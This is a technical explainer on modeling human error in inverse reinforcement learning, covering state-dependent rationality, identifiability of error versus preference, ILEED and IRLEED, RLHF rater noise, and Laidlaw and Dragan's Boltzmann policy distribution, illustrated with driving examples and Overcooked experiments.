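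In the route model, the noise at one place also affects choices at earlier places. The driver in the earlier example turns right two times in three because a right turn leads to two ways home and a left turn to only one. If β is 2 at the fork between those two ways and 1 elsewhere, which makes her choice at the fork less noisy, she turns right only 59% of the time. As β at the fork grows without limit, the figure approaches 50%. This happens because Mai and colleagues, like McFadden, attribute the noise to preferences that the analyst cannot see. A noisier fork gives her a better chance of finding a road she likes, so it is worth more to her. A modeler who regards the noise as error should leave out this bonus and compute Q from the costs alone.

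The data came from 1,832 car trips in the Swedish town of Borlänge, with more than 37,000 choices of road. Letting the noise vary added three parameters and improved the log-likelihood from −6303.9 to −6187.9. Mai and colleagues also repeatedly fitted the models to 80% of the trips and tested them on the rest. The average prediction error, measured as the negative log-probability of the route taken, fell from 3.392 to 3.336, which means the model gave the actual routes about 6% more probability.

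Describing the rewards better helped more than letting the noise vary. Adding a correction for overlapping routes while keeping one β lowered the error to 3.252. Making both changes lowered it to 3.204, so varying the noise still reduced the error a little further.

It is less clear whether this noise measures mistakes. β was about 9% higher for each additional road leading out of a junction, although we might expect complicated junctions to confuse drivers. The noise includes unobserved preferences, so this result does not show that people choose more carefully at those junctions. A β(s) can therefore improve predictions without measuring skill.

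### Poor features, unvisited states and errors with a direction

An error level that depends on the state can be only as accurate as the features used to describe that state. Suppose a driver errs at 2% of merges on her usual route and 40% of merges elsewhere, and she meets both equally often. If the features don't distinguish the two, the model gives both an error rate of about 21%, which is wrong for each. Lerner uses the same features for cost and for β, but the features that determine a merge's cost may not be the ones that make it confusing. The paper suggests trying separate features, and says that learning a new representation of states, actions or maneuvers may be the best option.

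*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) gives each person a learned expertise score that can vary by state. Letting the score vary by state did not improve performance in three of the four experiments, including the two that used human data. It mattered only in a simulated task made up of three separate skills.

Beliaev and colleagues also warn that useful state features are hard to learn when people have not explored all the states. If the driver has never merged on ice, her β there has to be extrapolated from other roads. Her β may be hard to estimate even in a state she has visited. Suppose she handles 20 merges without a mistake, with a value gap of 2. The best-fitting β for those merges is infinite, but her record is also compatible with an error rate of up to about 14%, which corresponds to a β of only 0.9.

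The modeler therefore needs a default value. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports gridworld experiments with demonstrators who ranged from random to optimal, sometimes with the wrong assumed β. Slightly underestimating β appeared better than overestimating it. These experiments used one β for all states, but they suggest that a low default is safer where data are scarce.

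A more basic objection is that β(s), like a single β, leaves out the direction of the error. If a driver wrongly cuts in at nine merges out of ten, no β of 0 or more at the merge can reproduce her behavior. A β of about −1.1 would do so if the value gap is 2, but the model would then absurdly predict that she drives off the ramp more than 99.9% of the time if she could lose 10 points by doing so.

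Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, vary how far ahead a person plans in each state, instead of varying the noise. This can explain errors in a consistent direction, such as those of the driver who keeps cutting in because she counts only the immediate reward. In this model, she can still choose well on a road where she looks further ahead.

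The model by Kim and colleagues contains several policies that pursue the same reward but add it up over different numbers of steps, then use a learned estimate of the reward after that. A second component assigns each policy a probability in each state. Kim and colleagues tested the model on recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 people driving on a simulated highway. In situations not used to fit the model, it predicted the next action correctly in 64.7% of cases on the street and 71.8% on the highway. With a mix of policies that stayed fixed throughout each run, it was correct in 61.7% and 67.5% of cases, so letting the mix vary by state added three to four percentage points.

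A simpler method that imitated the actions without inferring a reward did even better, with 68.9% and 79.4%. The evidence for the foresight explanation is also weaker than the evidence for improved prediction. Near other vehicles, the fitted model gave more weight to shorter planning on the street but to longer planning on the highway, and the size of each person's highway shift varied considerably between training runs.

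## Can a state-dependent error level be told apart from a preference?

Suppose an observer watches the driver for a year and finds that she errs in 1.8% of her decisions on the straight road and 26.9% at the merge. She may be less careful at the merge, with β = 2 on the road and β = 0.5 at the merge, while both mistakes lose her 2 points. Or she may be equally careful in both places, with β = 1, while needless braking on the road loses 4 points and cutting in at the merge loses 1. The softmax depends only on the product of β and the value gap, which is 4 on the road and 1 at the merge in both cases, so the two explanations predict exactly the same behavior.

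| Explanation | β on the road | β at the merge | Value gap on the road | Value gap at the merge | Average loss per merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She is careless at merges | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.54 |
| Little is at stake at merges | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.27 |

The last column matters to an assistant that can warn her. If each warning subtracts 0.4 points and always works, the assistant should warn her at merges only if the first explanation is right. Watching the same two places for another year would not settle which explanation is right.

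### What her choices reveal

For any two actions a and b, the local form of the model gives

ln(P(a | s) / P(b | s)) = β(s) × (Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)).

The observer can estimate the left-hand side from her choices. It can then assume any positive β(s), divide by it, and obtain value gaps that fit the choices perfectly. Some reward always produces these values, and the observer can compute it as

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × E[max Q(s′, a′)],

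where γ is a discount on later rewards, the maximum runs over the next actions a′, and the average E runs over the possible next states s′. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this formula to get from values to rewards. Every choice of β(s) therefore comes with its own reward, and they all fit equally well.

Within a single state, the driver's choices reveal how large her possible losses are relative to each other. If the log-odds of waiting over cutting in are 1, and of waiting over stopping are 2, then stopping loses twice as much as cutting in, relative to waiting, whatever her β at the merge. But the observer cannot compare the loss from a mistake at the merge with the loss from a mistake on the road.

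In Lerner's trajectory form, where β(s) multiplies the cost of each state, an observer can even exchange the weights for β and the weights for cost. The driver in the earlier example had weights (2, −1.5) for β and (1, 1) for cost. Exchanging them gives a very different person:

| | β on the road | β at the merge | Cost of the road | Cost of the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
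| Exchanged weights | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |

The original driver dislikes merges and is unreliable at them, while the other driver dislikes the open road and is most reliable when merging. The scaled costs are 2 and 1 for both, so any given trip is as likely for one driver as for the other. Lerner calls the parameters redundant in this situation and concludes that the model cannot generalize from one person's data.

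### A reward for every behavior

The confusion gets worse if the observer also considers errors that the softmax cannot describe. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call any rule that turns a reward into a policy a *planner*, so a planner contains all of a person's rationality and biases. They prove that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because there is always a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is.

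Take a driver who always holds steady on the straight road and always cuts in at the merge. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction gives three odd explanations of her behavior:

| Her reward | Her planner |
|---|---|
| Nothing matters to her | She does the same things whatever the reward |
| 1 point for each thing she in fact does | She takes the action with the most immediate reward |
| −1 point for each thing she in fact does | She takes the action with the least immediate reward |

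Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation of her behavior has to contain enough information to reproduce her policy, and the three odd ones contain little else. A reasonable explanation, in which she wants to merge safely but misjudges gaps, takes a longer program because it has to describe her aims and her biases separately. We cannot even use simplicity to tell what she wants from its opposite, because reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner adds almost nothing to the program.

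These arguments are partly informal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language. But more data does not solve the problem. In their setting, the observer already knows the person's whole policy, and they point out that watching the person in many other environments may not help either. The observer needs assumptions about the reward or the planner that cannot be learned from observation, which they call normative assumptions. They also note that people often agree about when someone is irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions.

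A softmax with a positive β(s) already assumes that the action a person takes most often in a state is the best one there. This strong assumption rules out a driver who always does what she likes least, and it leaves the observer unsure only about the size of value gaps in different states. But it is false for anyone who makes the same mistake most of the time.

### When the confusion does harm

For some purposes, the observer does not need to know the size of the gaps. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that assuming perfect choices leaves the observer's inferences vulnerable to any error in that assumption, while assuming a Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds of error. Skalse and Abate (2024) give exact conditions for this tolerance in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An observer who assumes a Boltzmann model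 will infer a reward with the right optimal policies if the person takes every action with some positive probability and the best actions with the highest probability.

A driver with a varying but positive β(s) meets this condition. An observer who wrongly assumes a constant β will still learn that the driver should hold steady on the road and wait at the merge. A robot that can follow the best policy exactly would lose nothing from this mistake.

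The ranking of imperfect policies is less safe. Skalse and Abate prove that the Boltzmann model preserves the whole ranking only if the observer's sole mistake is the value of a single β shared by all states. Suppose that the driver is careless at merges, so both gaps are 2, but the observer assumes β = 1 and infers gaps of 4 and 1. The observer must then choose between an autopilot that brakes needlessly in 10% of decisions on the road and one that cuts in at 15% of merges. Over 100 decisions of each kind, their actual losses are 20 and 30 points. The observer calculates losses of 40 and 15, so it picks the second autopilot, which is worse.

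Even with the right error model, a reward inferred in one environment can be wrong in another. In the first version of the driver's merge, cutting in gained 3 points but led one time in ten to a scrape that lost 50, for an average of −2. A driver who disliked cutting in by 2 points and didn't mind scrapes would behave identically. If other cars get automatic brakes and the risk of a scrape falls to one in a hundred, the driver who minds scrapes should start cutting in, because it now gains her 2.5 points on average, but the driver who dislikes cutting in should not. Skalse and Abate prove in general that none of the standard models can guarantee a reward that stays right when the environment's dynamics or the discount on later rewards changes.

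*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that the Boltzmann model is robust to any error in β, provided β is the same in every state, but not to a wrong discount or wrong dynamics. Small errors in the predicted behavior can matter too. A driver who waits at 51% of merges and one who waits at 49% behave almost identically, but a Boltzmann observer infers that they have opposite preferences.

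In the simulations by Chan and colleagues, treating biased people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10 worsened the inferred rewards far more than differences between the biases did. In one example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she can't see a better one further away. The observer concludes that the nearby reward can't be much worse than the distant one. No choice of β(s) would correct this inference, because the error comes from her short horizon.

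The gridworld experiments in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* suggested that if the observer has to guess β, a low guess is usually safer. The advantage was clearest with few demonstrations, where the method did best when it assumed a β below the true one. The experiments compared the probability that the learner and the demonstrator put on the best action, so the result concerns predicted choices more directly than inferred rewards.

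The example of the careful and hurried drivers, who respectively lose and gain 2 points by cutting in, suggests a reason. Suppose the observer considers both types equally likely and then sees a driver cut in once. With the correct β of 1, it should be 88% sure that she is hurried. With β = 0.5 it is 73% sure, and with β = 2 it is 98% sure. But careful drivers cut in 12% of the time, and when one does, the observer with β = 2 is almost certain that she is hurried. Doubling β lowers the average logarithm of the probability that the observer gives to the driver's true type about twice as much as halving β does.

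If a driver's β is 2 on the road and 0.5 at the merge, an observer who assumes a compromise of β = 1 everywhere will set it too high at the merge. Most of her mistakes happen there, so the observer will treat them as stronger evidence of her preferences than they are.

### Getting the stakes from somewhere else

The simplest remedy is to use a game whose payoffs the researchers set, because they then know the value gaps and can calculate β(s) from the error rates. But the player may also care about something other than the payoffs. For example, a driver who earns points for speed in a simulator may still avoid frightening the simulated drivers around her.

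Knowing how well people do overall can also help. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) assume that the observer sees one optimal person and several worse ones, and knows an upper limit on how much each of the worse ones loses. Their motivating example is a racing team that employs professionals, test drivers and young talents. Suppose an instructor always waits at the merge, a learner always cuts in, and the two drive identically everywhere else. If we know from trip times and repair bills that the learner loses at most 1.5 points per merge, then the value gap at the merge is at most 1.5, which rules out the explanation in which it is 2.

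The learner's mistakes are informative here because someone has measured the total loss they cause in the same units as everything else. Poiani and colleagues show that observing a learner as well as an expert adds information only about actions that the learner takes and the expert avoids, and only if the limit on her losses is tight. The observer must also know that the expert is optimal, which is hard to establish for human drivers.

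A modeler can instead assume that some feature of the situation affects only the error level. For instance, if a driver errs in 12% of merges in dry weather and 27% in rain, the product of β and the value gap has fallen from 2 to 1. If rain leaves the gap unchanged, her β has halved. But a scrape is probably more likely on a wet road, so the gap may have grown, and her β would then have fallen by more than half. The modeler can't tell from her choices whether rain changed the gap, so the estimate of β in rain depends on what the modeler assumes.

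Response times can also help tell the two apart. In the *drift-diffusion model*, a standard model of quick decisions in psychology, a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. If evidence builds up at a rate proportional to the value gap, the error rate follows the softmax, with a β proportional to the threshold. For a fixed error rate, the average decision time is proportional to the threshold divided by the rate. The careless driver at the merge has twice the gap and half the threshold of the driver with little at stake, so she should decide four times as fast. If her low β came from noisier evidence rather than a lower threshold, she would be only twice as fast. This test is easier to use in a laboratory than at a real merge, where the traffic largely determines when she has to decide.

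### Several people with one goal

Lerner's remedy is to observe several people who pursue the same goal, each with their own β(s). This breaks the exchange of weights. Suppose the cost of a place with traffic score x is 1 + x for everyone. Driver A has β = 2 − 1.5x and driver B has β = 1 + 0.5x. The observer can learn the two products

A: (2 − 1.5x)(1 + x) and B: (1 + 0.5x)(1 + x).

Only the factor 1 + x appears in both, so it must be the shared cost.

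Two states are too few for this method. If x is only 0 or 1, the scaled costs (β times the cost) are 2 and 1 for driver A, and 1 and 3 for driver B. A shared cost of 2 − 1.5x fits these numbers equally well if A has β = 1 + x and B has β = 0.5 + 5.5x. A third level of traffic would distinguish the two sets of weights. At x = 0.5, the original weights give B a scaled cost of about 1.9, and the alternative weights give 4.1.

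The solution also relies on the straight-line formulas for β and cost. Without them, an observer could double the cost of a place and halve everyone's β there, and the predicted behavior would be the same. Even if the drivers share a goal, the observer could then learn only how their β values compare at each place. For example, the observer could find that A's β at the merge is a third of B's, but not whether merging is difficult for both.

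One way to fill this gap is to assume that the best driver, here B, is equally reliable everywhere. If B errs in 1.8% of decisions in both places, the observer concludes that the value gaps are equal and that A has trouble with merges. If B's error rate also rises to 26.9% at the merge, the observer concludes that merging mistakes matter less. This method attributes error patterns that drivers share to the reward, and differences between drivers to skill. If a merge confuses everyone, the observer will therefore conclude that little is at stake there.

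### From labels to driving

Statisticians faced a similar problem long before roboticists did. The problem is deciding whom to trust when several people label the same images and nobody knows the correct labels. Beliaev and colleagues trace the standard answer to Dawid and Skene (1979). Their method starts with a guess at the correct labels, uses it to estimate each person's error rate, gives more weight to the more accurate people, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

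We can work out how accurate people are without an answer key by measuring how often they agree. Suppose three people label many images as "cat" or "dog" and are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, with independent mistakes. The first and second will agree on 74% of the images, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. These three rates are enough to calculate the three accuracies if we assume that most labelers are better than chance. We need that assumption because people who were right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree just as often. Armstrong and Mindermann say we cannot avoid this kind of assumption.

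Welinder and colleagues (2010) extended the approach to images that differ in difficulty and people who differ in competence and bias. In *ILEED* (Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators), Beliaev and colleagues applied the same idea to sequences of actions. Sequences are harder because demonstrators may not visit the same states, their actions affect which states come next, and several actions may be equally good.

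In ILEED, the vector f(s) lists how much each skill matters in state s, and the vector ωᵢ lists how good person i is at each skill. The person's expertise in that state is

ρᵢ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−f(s) · ωᵢ)),

which lies between 0 and 1. The person then follows a mixture of the best policy and random choice among the n actions:

Pᵢ(a | s) = ρᵢ(s) × P*(a | s) + (1 − ρᵢ(s)) / n.

For continuous actions such as steering, the model divides the spread of the best policy by ρᵢ(s), which widens it. The program learns the best policy P*, the state vectors and the skill vectors together by maximizing the probability of the recorded actions.

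Beliaev and colleagues give an example with three states and two skills. The first state needs one skill, the third needs the other, and the second needs both. In the third state, the best policy takes one action 80% of the time. Person 1 has a score of −1.79 for the skill needed there, which gives an expertise of 0.14. As a result, Person 1 takes that action only 40% of the time. Person 2 has the skill and takes the action 80% of the time. Plain imitation averages the two rates to get 60%, but ILEED can recover the 80%.

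ILEED looks for the best policy and does not try to infer a reward, so it never has to compare the stakes in different states. But it faces a similar confusion between the policy and the expertise. With two actions, the mixture formula becomes

Pᵢ(wait) − ½ = ρᵢ × (P*(wait) − ½).

Suppose one driver waits at 95% of merges and another at 80%. These rates fit a best policy of always waiting, with expertise levels of 0.9 and 0.6. They also fit a best policy of waiting 95% of the time, with levels of 1 and 0.67. The observer again learns only that the first driver has 1.5 times the expertise of the second.

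Shared skills can resolve this. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the true best policy is the only one that fits perfectly if the observer knows the state vectors f(s) and each vector is a suitable combination of the others. To lower everyone's expertise at the merge, an observer would then have to change people's skills, which would change the predictions for other states. A further condition rules out the coincidence that all these changes still fit the data. That coincidence becomes less likely with more people.

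The proof assumes that everyone visits every state, that mistakes are uniformly random, and that the observer knows the state vectors, which the program usually has to learn. If most drivers cut in at the merge, ILEED will learn to treat cutting in as correct.

### What ILEED gained from states

ILEED did better than competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, but nearly all of these results used one expertise level per person. In a simulated room with moving obstacles, the data came from one competent demonstrator and nine who acted almost at random. ILEED scored 0.91 out of a maximum of about 1, and plain imitation scored 0.18. With ten equally competent demonstrators, ILEED still scored 0.94 to plain imitation's 0.63, so part of its advantage must come from something other than telling good demonstrators from bad ones.

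The gains on human data were smaller. Six people of varying skill controlled a robot arm that had to place a square nut on a rod. ILEED averaged 66.4 over seven combinations of their recordings, against 61.6 for the strongest imitation method. The two methods tied at 78.0 when recordings from all six people were included.

In a third experiment, Beliaev and colleagues divided chess players into five groups by rating and gave ILEED only their endgame moves. The estimated expertise rose with each higher-rated group, from 0.921 in the weakest to 0.933 in the strongest, although the top two groups differed by only 0.0001. This order is encouraging because ILEED did not have the ratings. But the estimates are averages, so they do not show whether ILEED could identify the positions in which a given group plays badly.

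Letting expertise vary by state helped only in the fourth experiment, which consisted of three simulated tasks in a row: unlocking a door, passing through a gap in a strip of lava, and crossing an empty room. Each of three artificial demonstrators had mastered one task and acted mostly at random in the others. Beliaev and colleagues varied how often the demonstrators chose good actions outside their specialty. They also tested versions of ILEED that left out either the state or the demonstrator's identity.

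| How often demonstrators act well outside their specialty | Full ILEED | ILEED without states | ILEED without identities | Plain imitation | Best demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

In the noisiest setting, the program needed information about both who was acting and where. Either one alone helped little, because every task had one expert and two people who were nearly useless at it. The advantage shrinks as the demonstrators improve, and when all of them are good at everything, ILEED does slightly worse than the best one. Plain imitation falls short by about as much, so the expertise model is probably not the cause.

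This experiment is close to an ideal case for state-dependent expertise because the skills are separate, the states reveal which skill is relevant, and the errors are random by construction. Beliaev and colleagues also say that they have not checked whether ILEED's estimated expertise levels match the true ones when expertise varies by state.

### A biased reward instead of a varying β

Three years later, two members of the same team, Beliaev and Pedarsani, dropped the state-dependent expertise in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2025). They object that ILEED can represent people only as noisy versions of an expert. Their new method, IRLEED, gives each person i a single βᵢ and a *reward bias* εᵢ, the difference between the reward the person pursues and the true reward R. The person follows a softmax with coefficient βᵢ over the values under the reward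 R + εᵢ. In this model, a driver who underestimates how bad a scrape is can cut in at nearly every merge and still have a high β.

This gives errors a direction, but it makes error even harder to separate from preference. A person's behavior depends only on the product βᵢ × (R + εᵢ). For any shared reward R and any positive βᵢ the observer picks, some bias εᵢ gives the same product. Beliaev and Pedarsani mention the extreme case, in which the shared reward is zero and each person's behavior comes entirely from bias. To prevent this, they penalize large biases by their squares.

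What counts as an error depends on the penalty. Suppose three drivers have the same β and value cutting in, relative to waiting, at −2, −2 and +1. The shared value with the smallest total squared bias is their average, −1. If all three valued cutting in at +1, the method would estimate a shared value of +1 and find no bias. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that they cannot guarantee a better estimate of the reward than standard inverse reinforcement learning provides.

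Beliaev and Pedarsani's experiments nevertheless show clear gains when demonstrators differ. In gridworlds, where they generated the demonstrations from their own model, IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than a standard method's. The improvement was greatest when demonstrators had strong biases but little noise. In a simulated moon landing with biased and noisy demonstrators, IRLEED scored 1.34 times as high as the best demonstrator when it learned from recordings alone. ILEED scored 0.84 times as high as the best demonstrator, and IQ-Learn, the standard method on which they built IRLEED, scored 0.81 times as high. With clean demonstrations, all three matched the best demonstrator.

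The only human data came from two Atari games. Beliaev and Pedarsani combined recordings of skilled human players with those of a trained program:

| Training data | Game | ILEED | IQ-Learn | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program and people | Space Invaders | 802 | 755 | 910 |
| Program and people | Qbert | 5,511 | 8,182 | 9,336 |
| People only | Space Invaders | 110 | 179 | 123 |
| People only | Qbert | 0 | 809 | 1,087 |

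On the combined data, IRLEED was on average 17% better than IQ-Learn and 41% better than ILEED. But the human recordings differed in color and timing from the test games, which is why every method did badly using the recordings alone. The result shows that IRLEED can benefit somewhat from mismatched data, but it provides little evidence about human biases. The comparison with ILEED also does not isolate the effect of the reward bias, because the two methods differ in how they use the game's dynamics as well.

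### Raters who find some questions harder than others

The same confusion affects the training of chatbots from human comparisons. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. If β = 1, A is better by 0.4 points. If the question is instead about a drug dose that few raters can judge, so that β = 0.1, A is better by 4 points. A program that uses one β for all questions will infer the same gap in both cases, so it will treat a dangerous mistake about the dose as no worse than a small flaw in the answer to an easy question.

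*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics behind this training, describes several methods that give each rater a separate β. Of the more recent methods, one from 2026 lets rationality vary with the type of context, and another, by Liu and colleagues (2025), predicts it from rater characteristics such as demographics. The review leaves open under what conditions sparse, noisy and conflicting comparisons can identify what these methods try to learn.

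Ratings of similar prompts suggest that the noise is large. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares each person's scores on pairs of similar prompts and counts the scores as conflicting if they differ by at least 15 points. The typical rater gave conflicting scores on more than half of these pairs in PRISM and about a third in PluriHarms, two of the rating collections it examines. A program judged which prompts were similar, so some of the conflicts may reflect real differences between the questions or answers.

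Repeating a comparison does not separate a low β from a small gap between the answers, because both make raters change their minds equally often. Repeated scores are more useful. If a rater gives the same answer 40 points one week and 70 the next, the spread measures her noise in the same units as the gap between two answers. A researcher could then estimate both the noise and the gap for each type of question, provided the rater uses the scale consistently. This would still miss errors that she repeats, such as always giving the longer answer ten extra points.

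## How do models over whole policies work?

Laidlaw and Dragan's work on policies starts from errors that people repeat. In their main example, a commuter can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest and has the highest reward, but she takes route A four days in a row. An observer who knows her reward and assumes Boltzmann noise will predict with high confidence that she will take B on the fifth day, because the model treats each day's choice as independent of the others.

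Her detour is a *systematic error*, a deviation that a person repeats in the same direction in the same or similar states. Such errors can come from biases, muscle memory, limited mental resources or false beliefs, such as the belief that route B is closed.

The example assumes that the observer knows the reward, which rules out the possibility that she simply likes a café on route A.

### A distribution over policies

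In a policy-space model, the random draw selects a whole policy instead of an action or a trajectory. Laidlaw and Dragan's *Boltzmann policy distribution* gives each policy π the probability

P(π) ∝ exp(β J(π)),

where J(π) is the *expected return*, the total discounted reward that someone following π would collect on average. The person keeps the same policy throughout, so an observer can learn about it from her actions. By Bayes' rule,

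P(π | actions so far) ∝ P(π) × π(a₁ | s₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × …

The forecast for the next action is the average of π(a | s) over all policies, weighted by their updated probabilities. Before the first day, policies that nearly always take route B have the most weight. Each walk along route A multiplies a policy's weight by that policy's probability of choosing A, which is close to zero for policies that favor B. After four days, policies that favor A have most of the weight.

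### Three errors in three merges

Suppose again that drivers err at 26.9% of merges on average. If errors are independent from one merge to the next, the forecast for a driver's next merge stays at 26.9% even after that driver has cut in at three merges out of three.

Now suppose that each driver has a personal error rate, drawn once from a Beta(0.269, 0.731) distribution. This distribution has an average of 0.269 and puts most drivers' rates near 0 or 1. If a driver has made k errors in n merges, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (0.269 + k) / (1 + n) that the driver will make an error at the next merge.

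| What the observer has seen | Forecast with independent noise | Forecast with personal error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| One cut-in | 26.9% | 63% |
| Three cut-ins | 26.9% | 82% |
| Three cut-ins, then one wait | 26.9% | 65% |
| Three waits | 26.9% | 7% |

The forecast moves quickly because the distribution's two parameters add up to 1, which gives the starting assumption only as much weight as one observed merge. A Beta(2.69, 7.31) distribution has the same average but ten times the weight, so three cut-ins would raise the forecast only to 44%. To choose between these distributions, a modeler needs data on the same drivers at repeated merges.

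This simplifies the Boltzmann policy distribution by covering only one state and ignoring reward. The full model covers every state and gives less weight to habits that earn less reward.

### How a program approximates the distribution

A policy specifies the probability of every action in every state, so a program can't list all the possible policies for any realistic task. Laidlaw and Dragan instead use a neural network f(s, z) that takes the state s and a list of random numbers z, called a *latent vector*, and outputs a probability for each action. If the program draws z once and keeps it fixed, the network acts as one policy, and drawing a new z gives another.

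They illustrate this with a small simulated orchard, in which a person walks around an obstacle to pick apples and bring them back. After training, one of the latent vector's two numbers controlled which way the person went around the obstacle on the way to the tree, and the other controlled which way they went around it on the way back.

The training has to make the network produce policies with the right probabilities. Laidlaw and Dragan minimize the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between the network's policies and the Boltzmann policy distribution. This is the same as maximizing

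β × (average return of the policies) + (entropy of the distribution over policies).

The first term favors good policies, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can increase it. The entropy term rewards variety. Without it, the network could produce the same optimal policy for every z.

Entropy is very hard to calculate for a distribution with so many dimensions, so Laidlaw and Dragan estimate it indirectly. They choose a *base distribution*, which describes how likely each policy would be if reward didn't matter. The entropy then equals a constant minus the KL divergence from the network's distribution to this base. To estimate the divergence, they train a second network, the *discriminator*, to distinguish the first network's policies from policies drawn from the base. A perfectly trained discriminator gives each policy the score

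d(π) = ln(q(π) / p(π)),

where q is the density of the policy under the first network and p is its density under the base distribution. The average score of the first network's policies is exactly the divergence, so the quantity to maximize becomes the average of β J(π) − d(π). In practice, the discriminator sees only ten states and actions from each policy, because training became unstable with more. The entropy estimate therefore reflects short samples of behavior.

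Laidlaw and Dragan build the base distribution by drawing the action probabilities in each state independently from a *Dirichlet distribution*, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two actions. Its single parameter, α, sets how consistent people are before the model accounts for reward. At α = 1, all combinations of action probabilities are equally likely. At α = 0.2, which they use in most experiments, a typical policy takes the same action nearly every time it reaches a given state.

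For a driver with only one kind of merge, we can calculate the Boltzmann policy distribution without a neural network. The base distribution is Beta(0.2, 0.2), and the reward shifts it toward waiting. If we choose β so that the average error rate is again 26.9%, three consecutive cut-ins raise the forecast probability of another to about 92%, compared with 82% in the simpler model.

The formula can also connect different states, but only if the value of an action in one state depends on what the person does in another. Our driver's two errors don't interact, because each loses a fixed number of points and leads to the same road. So exp(β J(π)) splits into one factor for the straight road and one for the merge, and we can't learn anything about how she merges from her habit of needless braking. If the trained network links such states, the link comes from the approximation, not the formula.

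The last step is to predict the person's actions. Laidlaw and Dragan first tried to estimate which values of z fitted the person's past actions, using a separate bell curve for each number in z. This was slow, and it can't represent someone who might always go left or might always go right. Their second method skips estimating z. They sampled 50,000 policies, recorded one run of each, and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each action from everything before it. To predict well, the transformer has to learn to use past actions much as Bayes' rule prescribes.

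### Predicting people in Overcooked

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the model on recordings of pairs of people playing the cooperative cooking game Overcooked in three kitchens. Each run lasted about three minutes. They compared its predictions with those of *behavior cloning*, which learns to imitate actions directly. They trained the behavior cloning model on recordings of other people in the same kitchens.

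The Boltzmann policy distribution predicted the players' next actions nearly as well as behavior cloning, although its training used no human data. It did best with α = 0.2, which fits the assumption that people are consistent. For each kitchen, Laidlaw and Dragan show a player who returned to the same state several times and repeated the same poor action. The Boltzmann policy distribution adapted its predictions, while the plain Boltzmann model kept making the same wrong one.

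The overall comparison makes the plain Boltzmann model look worse than it is. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing, so a model could score well by predicting inaction. This is why a version of the policy-space model with no information about reward did almost as well as the full one. When Laidlaw and Dragan excluded the "stay" actions, the version without reward information did badly and the plain Boltzmann model improved, but the full model still beat both. They also gave the two Boltzmann models the same β of 10, the lowest that still led to reasonable play, instead of fitting β to human behavior. A plain Boltzmann model with a fitted β might have predicted better.

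### Working with a simulated partner

To test collaboration, Laidlaw and Dragan trained robot players with partners from each human model. They then paired the robots with a simulated person, a behavior-cloning model trained on recordings of players that they had set aside. Robots trained with the Boltzmann policy distribution did better in all three kitchens than those trained with the plain Boltzmann model, and nearly as well as those trained with a model of real players.

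Some of the robots could also use the person's earlier actions, which should help them adapt to their partner if people have lasting habits. These robots did about as well as those without this memory, so the benefit of the policy-space model seems to have come from training with varied partners and not from learning about the current one.

Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that policies with memory are hard to train. The simulated partner may also have given the robots little to learn. It chose its actions from the current state alone and imitated many people at once, which probably averaged out their individual habits.

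Later work supports the first explanation. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help build houses in Minecraft without seeing the plans. When they used the same standard algorithm as in the Overcooked study, memory again did not help. The assistant built 0% of the house with memory and about 2% without it. They then separated prediction from action. One network predicted both the plan and the person's next action, and a search procedure used these predictions to choose what the assistant did. This assistant built 27% of the house and reduced the simulated person's building actions from about 200 to 158. But it used its memory largely to work out the plan, so this is only indirect evidence about learning a person's habits.

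Predicting a partner's behavior also helped in games with real people. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) compares three versions of an Overcooked agent in five kitchens. One version predicts what its partner will do and chooses its own actions accordingly. For example, if it expects the person to deliver a finished soup, it can prepare onions for the next one. This version had the highest average score in every kitchen, although not all the differences were statistically significant.

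Researchers can't tell from a low score alone whether an agent failed to predict its partner or failed to use the prediction. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) describes a way to check for the first failure. The agent predicts the next state of the kitchen, and researchers compare the partner's predicted movement with the real one.

### What the model requires

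The rules of Overcooked determine the reward, but an observer on a road would have to infer it. A repeated cut-in could be either a bad habit or a preference. Laidlaw and Dragan expect their model to improve reward inference because it predicts people better, but they did not test this.

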